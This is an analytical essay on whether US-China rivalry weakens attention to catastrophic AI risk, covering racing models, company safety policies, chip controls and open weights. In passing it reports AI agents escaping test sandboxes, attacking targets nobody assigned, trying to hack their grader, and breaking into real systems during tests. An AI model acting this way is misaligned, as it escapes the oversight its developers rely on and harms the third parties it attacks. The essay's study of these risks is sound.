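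In her scenario Beijing takes the accident very seriously but hides it from foreigners, which would be bad for everyone else, who might be running the same model. Secrecy would reduce Beijing's own attention only if local officials or companies hid the accident from Beijing. Chinese rules already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Companies are most likely to leave out near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage. Yet near misses are the best evidence that could persuade a body like CAICT to raise its estimate of how likely a loss of control is.

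A Chinese case in gene editing had a better outcome. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. In 2021, less than two and a half years after his announcement, an amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo in a person, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

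But the gene-editing case was unusually easy for officials to handle. He Jiankui announced the experiment himself, so they could not hide it. They could blame one scientist, and a ban cost the economy almost nothing. An accident at a leading AI company would probably differ in all three ways. The company might be the only one to know about it, the local leaders who had courted the company would share the embarrassment, and a strict rule could slow an industry that the state is counting on for growth.

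The WeChat research lies somewhere in between. Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, what it had found, and Bruce Dang of Calif said that Tencent's engineers were responsive and fixed the problems quickly. A Chinese company can evidently work well with foreigners on a dangerous flaw. But Calif had found the flaw and could publish it anyway, so Tencent had little to gain by keeping quiet.

The argument about secrecy is the most convincing of the three against political control, at least for accidents that only insiders know about. An official who fears for his job has reason to hide an accident even if he has nothing against AI safety. American companies also have reasons to hide accidents, but journalists and former employees can expose them at less personal risk than in China.

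### Would the Party fear an AI that nobody controls?

The main argument that the aim of political control increases attention to catastrophic risk is that the Party wants no rival for power, and a runaway AI would be one. An AI that seized computing power or money would threaten whoever governed the country, so even a leader who cared only about keeping power would have reason to prevent that.

Xi appears to accept this. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he asked people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in MIRI's translation. Two years earlier, the Party's Third Plenum had listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, according to an *Economist* article that MIRI quotes. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks Xi's self-interest in maintaining order leaves a shrinking opportunity for talks with Washington about risk.

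The objection is that the Party's experience is mostly in controlling what people see, which is different from controlling what a model does. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture.

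China Media Project tested R1-0528, the same DeepSeek model that American government testers had found so easy to jailbreak. It reached the model through an outside provider, so the political answer probably came from the model's training and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek had apparently trained its model to give the Party's line on Uyghurs but not to resist a common trick for getting dangerous help. The comparison is imperfect because China Media Project asked a plain question without trying a jailbreak. But an official who saw only the political answer could easily conclude that the model was under control.

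Fear for the Party's rule can also lead to the wrong remedies. The tighter information control that Chen Yixin wants would not stop an agent from copying itself. The fear is a real motive, but whether it leads to useful work depends on whether officials see the threat as a hostile person or as the AI itself.

### Would China use its power to stop AI?

The easiest premise to support is that China can halt AI development. According to CNA, companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. They released major products only after the rules took effect that August. The delay hindered China's effort to catch up with ChatGPT. It is also evidence that growth doesn't always take priority, although the rules dealt mainly with content.

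The legal basis for a halt is less clear than the practical power to order one. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, who proposed the "safety valve" law, rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks affect whole systems at once. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's plans have since become vaguer. China's leaders probably wouldn't wait for a law in an emergency, but a law would still help because it could set the conditions for a halt before anyone had a reason to argue about them.

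A halt also has to come in time, which depends on honest reporting, and China's handling of COVID-19 called that into question. Beijing closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days after its experts confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. By then more than three weeks had passed since Li's warning, and a self-copying program could spread widely in that time.

The biggest problem is Beijing's willingness to halt work on dangerous AI. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find security flaws automatically. According to Mint, this alarmed Chinese officials, who pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said that it had. The push may have been a reasonable way to defend Chinese networks, but it encouraged development of a capability that officials considered dangerous instead of halting it.

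China's refusal to slow down with American companies is weaker evidence of inattention to catastrophic risk. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A government could reject a rival's pause and still stop a dangerous project of its own. So far, though, there is no public case of Beijing halting a frontier model because of what the model could do.

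### A test of the rival explanation

The main rival explanation is that Chinese developers trail American ones, which could make the danger seem far off whatever the Party's priorities. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things than those in Chinese ones, according to Mint.

The explanations predict different things as Chinese models improve:

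| Main cause of low attention | What should happen to concern | What should happen to binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | It rises, starting with the abilities that models gain first | They begin to cover those abilities |
| Political control | It stays low, or turns towards content and foreign enemies | They keep concentrating on content |

Cyberattacks are the best test of the distance explanation, because Chinese models have improved most visibly there. In late 2025 researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions published PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tasks. The seven frontier models they tested could exploit some simple flaws, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that models didn't yet pose a significant threat. Within a year Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot had limited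 Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the government had proposed export controls, all because of models' cyberattack capabilities. Concern rose along with capability, as the distance explanation predicts.

Leading companies have also raised safety concerns. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Tang and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have recently discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, that warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Official guidance has also become more urgent. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2026, describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control.

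The danger's distance doesn't explain other parts of the record well. The first official scenario of AI takeover dates from September 2024, more than a year before PACEbench found that models were still poor hackers, so some specialists were worried well before the danger was close. In biology, Concordia found that DeepSeek's model beat human baselines on some tests, yet no Chinese rule requires developers to run such tests. Political control could explain the missing rule, but so could the usual delay between a new capability and a rule about it. However, TC260 dropped its sentence on weapons and self-replication from the filing standard in November 2025, while Chinese models were getting better. Delay doesn't explain that change, though the difficulty of checking compliance might.

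Chen's essay is what the political explanation predicts. By September 2026 the danger from AI was much more obvious, and he turned it into a warning about hostile foreigners and public opinion. Xi's remarks on loss of control and the *Qiushi* article on human survival fit the explanation much less well. A defender could say that such things are easy to say and that the binding rules still concentrate on content. That is fair, but the political explanation is then consistent with concern staying low, turning towards content, or rising only in words, so any one of these outcomes gives it less support.

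The test itself also has a problem, because American models improved over the same period and the most alarming incidents involved American agents. Chinese officials may therefore have been reacting more to news from abroad than to progress at home. For example, Wang's warning about models that escape test environments came weeks after Kimi K3 had got around a British sandbox, but her mention of attacks on real systems fits OpenAI's agents better.

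The distance explanation accounts better for the rise in concern since 2024, while political control accounts better for which harms have become legal duties. The mandatory standard for agents could help show how much each matters. If it requires tests of whether an agent stays inside its limits and stops when told to, regulators will have used their powers against a new danger as it came closer, which would fit the distance explanation. If it mostly requires agents to avoid forbidden content, the political explanation will look much stronger.

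The feeling that the frontier is distant may also be mistaken. Thorbecke reports that Qian has argued China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many people in the West realise, partly because its researchers use different terms for it. Tang plans for Z.ai to spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Officials who wait until Chinese developers reach the frontier could start watching for the most dangerous research only after it has begun.

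### The American comparison

The United States has a free press and competitive elections, but its government has also resisted restraints on AI. In September 2026, as AI researchers and executives warned of disaster, President Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI almost entirely positive but said it needed caution. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. During the visit, Xi asked him for closer coordination to keep AI under human control.

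A government without one-party rule can therefore also give catastrophic AI risk a low priority. The comparison also weakens the idea that censorship is the main obstacle in China. Employees of leading AI companies had openly asked the US government for rules to slow AI down, and the president still refused. The Chinese government might also refuse, even if Chinese scientists could campaign just as freely.

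The Chinese and US governments both want AI for growth and national strength, but only China's has a ruling party to protect from criticism. That makes the pursuit of growth and strength a more likely reason than political control that neither has put firm limits on its developers. Political control could still have an effect in China, since two governments can neglect the same risk for different reasons. Washington also hasn't rejected all safety work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

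## Does competition with China make American developers and the US government do less about safety?

American politicians and executives often argue that the United States can't slow down its AI work because China wouldn't. They worry that precautions take time, so whoever takes them may finish second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model of this idea to show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one more likely by racing.

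### The racing model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

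Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The capability lead, Δ, is the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. Its own AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it.
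3. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e).
4. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by racing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 would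 let the leader raise its safety to 0.8.

More competitors raise the risk of disaster, because the runner-up is then usually closer to the leader. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average risk of about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the risk would fall to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead gets less benefit from dropping a precaution, since doing so may not change who wins.

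The model supports two different policies. One is to increase America's lead. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, argues for this on the grounds that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution. The other is to reduce enmity, for example through joint projects or agreements on common aims.

These results depend on strong assumptions, so the 60% in the example is not a forecast. In the model, the first powerful AI settles the contest, so there is no reward for coming second. Each team chooses its safety level once, and no government can make it choose a higher one. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although in practice some safety work improves the product, since customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions. A disaster is equally bad for everyone, which gives the leader a reason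 to use its lead to take precautions. A company that thought disaster unlikely might instead use its lead to increase profits.

### What American officials say and do

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes calls to slow AI development and says that "whoever wins AI wins". At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". These remarks are weak evidence that competition with China causes neglect of safety, because politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons could also cite China to argue against it.

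An executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 is better evidence, because it directed officials to act. One reason he gave for the order was that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order was not mainly about catastrophic risk, since its targets included laws on issues such as algorithmic discrimination, but it did put state safety rules at greater legal risk.

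### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears both runaway AI and a Chinese lead. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he once thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

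He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets nobody had assigned it, sacrificed some of its own members for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

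He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
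- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

But Amodei says, in Kumari's account, that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He wants the United States to widen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and by preventing smuggling, remote use of data centres and the theft of model weights. This is close to the racing model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how much it can do about safety.

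He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at about six to seven months, so if Chinese developers kept their current speed, they would overtake American developers well before the extra year was up.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American developers did, because they train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and read about promising techniques. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies built models as fast as before but released them six months later, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated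 AI research would shrink the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

If ChinaTalk is right, American officials could require longer testing before release without losing much of the US lead over China. But the delays wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, where Amodei expects the worst problems to begin.

In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons were that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, so he might well oppose a pause even if China had no AI industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it.

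The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to regulate the pace of frontier AI more generally. Federal law now requires far less. So Amodei is asking for rules that would bind his own company, despite his fear of China.

Amodei also argues that competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He gives no figures, and he has an obvious reason to believe that his company improves its rivals. The effect would also be weaker on Chinese companies, since few engineers choose between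 Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation). Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced this promise with ones that depend on what competitors do.

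Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes competition between developers as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

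OpenAI made its safety promises more flexible in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections.

| Developer | Situation | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still has a significant lead |
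| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements |

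None of these clauses mentions China. Anthropic writes about "competitors" and OpenAI about "another frontier AI developer", so an American company could trigger any of them. The clauses are good evidence that competition weakens safety promises, but not that competition from China in particular does.

Chinese companies could still affect how the clauses work. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities, so one of them could release Anthropic from that duty by getting close to building a highly capable model and keeping its safety tests secret. But the American company xAI, which got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, could have the same effect.

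Neither of Anthropic's first two promises to delay applies if a careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic is then neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors. Anthropic may still delay in that situation, but it no longer promises to. A close rival also produces the lowest safety level in the racing model. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic issued in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

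OpenAI's clause has more conditions. Before loosening its safeguards, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that helps them attack a power grid, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks.

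A Chinese developer is a likely trigger, since Chinese companies publish the weights of powerful models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. An American open model could have the same effect. The requirement at stake is OpenAI's promise, in its *Preparedness Framework*, not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

### What OpenAI did after DeepSeek-R1

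DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests and cost users much less to run. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and announced that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese model changed an American developer's release plans.

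A release that OpenAI clearly rushed is harder to find. The company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on schedule on 31 January. Three days before R1 appeared, Altman had said that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that OpenAI would ship it in about two weeks. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, but it didn't publish the agent's safety report until 25 February. That gap may be a sign of haste, but nobody outside the company can tell whether R1 caused it without knowing OpenAI's earlier plans.

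OpenAI also faced competition from American rivals. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's new framework of April 2025 came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had reported that some testers now got days instead of months, and linked the shorter reviews to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

*Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* records that Amodei responded to R1 by calling for stronger controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese success can thus lead an American company to ask for restrictions on China without becoming less careful itself.

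### The pauses of 2026

The best counterevidence is that American companies stopped some of their most valuable work in 2026 while Chinese developers kept going. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. For two weeks it paused the training that prepares models for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many other projects related to Astra or cyberattacks had to wait until they met a stricter security standard.

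Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, set no deadline for restarting. She said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The restrictions continued into the autumn. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and admits that these requirements slow its releases.

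Anthropic found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests. At the end of August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that competition with China doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, only about 7% of a lead of six to seven months. In the racing model, too, a leader gives up some of its lead for safety. So we can't infer from the pauses what OpenAI would do if DeepSeek were level with it.

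OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons for caution, separate from any concern about catastrophe. Its agents had attacked another company's systems, which exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and a loss of customers. The prospect of rivals catching up can be a reason for more safety work as well as less, because a company that expects others to build powerful hacking models soon has good reason to strengthen its own defences first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that he felt urgency both to raise standards and to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

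### State laws passed despite the rivalry

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban had said that differing state rules would help China win. Two months later California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

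These laws partly make up for the weaker company promises, because a developer can't rewrite California law when competition gets tougher, as it can its own framework. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for both laws. OpenAI has since published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union.

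But the laws mostly require companies to disclose their plans, and let them decide how much risk to accept. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used for anything risky. That objection would have applied even without competition from China.

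The argument about China has been much more successful in the White House than in state governments or, on that occasion, the Senate. That makes it hard to argue that the rivalry alone prevents American regulation.

### Would American companies race without China?

American companies would probably rush even without competition from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, because they have plenty of reason to race each other. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) attributes the rush to a race among "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" for market share and investors' money. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning that race and notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applied to everyone would suit the leading company, so Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. His argument doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

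In the racing model, the leader's safety level depends on the runner-up. For a leading American company, the runner-up is usually another American company. If every team has the same enmity, removing a Chinese developer from third or fourth place leaves the leader's safety level unchanged.

China could still matter if its enmity were much greater. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works with different ones. Each rival limits the leader's safety level to the leader's lead over that rival divided by the rival's enmity, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese one would allow only 0.3, although it is three times as far behind. China's effect therefore depends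 on how much risk a Chinese developer would take to stop an American company from winning, which Americans can only guess.

Congress could largely solve the domestic part of the problem, competition among American companies, by regulating them all at once. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Competition with China therefore probably affects American safety mainly by giving US officials a reason to reject the one measure that would let the companies slow down together.

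It is unclear whether officials believe that reason. In December 2025, the same month as his order against state laws, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chips are China's greatest weakness in AI, so the sales would help it catch up. Defenders of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, a government that put the race above everything else would be unlikely to sell its rival the equipment it most needs, which suggests that commercial interests also shape American policy.

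Companies can benefit from the argument about China too. Anthropic says in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chip controls would serve that aim and also hold back companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's models. The security argument may be correct, but Anthropic would have reason to make it even if it were weak.

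Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, we should assume that the United States would still control it. The last question weakens the case against restraint the most, because winning the race is worth much less to a country that loses control of the AI it has built.

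Researchers could measure how much the argument sways voters by describing the same safety law to everyone in a survey, telling a random half that China might take the lead, and comparing support between the two groups. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran a similar experiment in 2018 with 2,000 American adults. They varied the arguments people read about an AI arms race with China, then asked whether the US should spend more on military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. On average, people weakly agreed with both. But every version mentioned China and neither question was about safety rules, so the experiment can't show how much mentioning China changes support for regulation.

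Polls suggest that Americans would accept some delay in AI development for the sake of safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey for SCSP, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The question didn't warn that China could take the lead, and support for the rules might have been lower if it had.

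## Does competition with the United States change China's pace or its safety measures?

Competition puts more direct pressure on China than on the United States, because Washington can restrict the chips that Chinese developers need. It also affects what Chinese officials fear, how Chinese companies win customers abroad, and what Beijing will agree to in talks.

### What chip controls do to China's pace

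In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips to China. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month, and DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers.

The United States has since loosened some of its rules on chip exports. In January 2026 it allowed sales to China of chips 13 times as powerful as the previous limit, as long as China received no more than half as many of each product as American customers did. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, called this "strategically incoherent" because strict enforcement would block most or all exports, while loose enforcement would not address the worries behind the controls.

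Few of the newly permitted chips seem to have reached China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that by May Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. This was partly because Washington required a share of the revenue and made the chips pass through the United States for testing, which added to Chinese worries about tampering and backdoors. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese orders for the H200 were still scarce because China was building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

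Chinese developers rely on partners abroad for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei's chips were as good. This effort to get around the controls is the best evidence that the controls slow them down. Tech Policy Press adds that the chip shortage makes it hard for a company to serve its users and train its next model at the same time.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close the foreign route by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect three days later, so it is too early to see any effect on Chinese training.

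Nobody knows how large the slowdown has been, because that depends on what Chinese developers would have built with all the chips they wanted. Fudan University cites a Stanford finding that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. The gap could be larger in hacking or scientific research. But the controls clearly haven't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier.

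There is also good evidence that China is becoming more self-reliant. Chinese products made up more than 41% of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek's V4 model works with several Chinese chip platforms. Chinese hopes for an alternative to American technology predate the controls, going back about 15 years according to the Trivium China Podcast. But the controls gave companies a practical reason to use Chinese chips that they might otherwise have avoided. The weak demand for the H200 suggests that relaxing the controls won't easily reverse this shift.

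Chip controls could either improve or reduce safety. Slower developers reach dangerous capabilities later, which gives regulators more time. But a company that is short of chips has less computing power for safety tests that earn it nothing. In the racing model, a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful, but greater enmity offsets this. If chip controls increased both the lead and the enmity by half, the leader's safety level wouldn't change.

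### Why Beijing rejects a shared slowdown

According to the Trivium China Podcast, Beijing issued a diplomatic statement rejecting the September 2026 proposals for a coordinated slowdown with the United States or its laboratories. The *Global Times* questioned Dario Amodei's motives, and a *China Daily* opinion article called his letter a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

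A country that is behind would dislike an equal slowdown because it would make the same sacrifice as the leader and still be behind. Suppose Chinese developers trail American developers by six months and both countries halve their pace. The Chinese developers would then need a year to reach the level the Americans have today, and the Americans would still be ahead at that point.

American officials have given Beijing reasons to suspect this is the aim. In May Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance". Amodei's own proposal combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls. At a press conference in November, Trump promised joint safeguards with China and also said "Whoever wins SI wins" ("SI" is his term for AI), according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued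 positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

Xi has objected to stretching the concept of national security, and Beijing sees the American case for chip controls as an example of this. The two countries have a similar dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Before the May summit, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Trivium reports that China now calls a ban on distillation an unfair trading practice and an attempt at technological dominance.

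The Chinese objection to a slowdown is reasonable, but it can be repeated indefinitely, because a country that is behind can always ask to catch up first and the country in front has no reason to wait. The Trump administration makes a similar argument, that the United States can't slow down because China isn't.

Rules based on what a model can do may be easier for China to accept than rules about speed. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin in November 2026, argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests at the same level of capability, Chinese developers could still catch up. American companies would usually have to run the tests first, since their models would reach that level sooner.

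### Open weights as a way to compete

The chip shortage also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models. A company that can't serve every customer from its own data centres can let customers run the model on theirs. Tech Policy Press notes that open release also brings start-ups attention, investors and talent. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes benefits for the state too, including a larger ecosystem for Chinese chips and the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries. So an American policy meant to slow China down probably encourages the kind of release that makes safeguards easiest to remove.

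The US government has also made open models more attractive to customers who want a model that nobody can take away from them. The Commerce Department decided to ban Anthropic's model Fable 5, then reversed the decision. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, reports that this damaged trust among AI users around the world. The defence contractor Palantir told customers that they could use open-weight models to "control their fate".

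Winning these customers could bring a lasting advantage. Lawfare describes a contest over whose models become the "base layers" on which everyone else builds, and argues that an early position grows stronger over time. American officials are trying to limit the use of Chinese models. The annual defence budget bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The administration is also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis. If Beijing ordered its developers to stop publishing their best models, it would weaken China's position in a contest that Washington is trying hard to win.

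### China's own export controls

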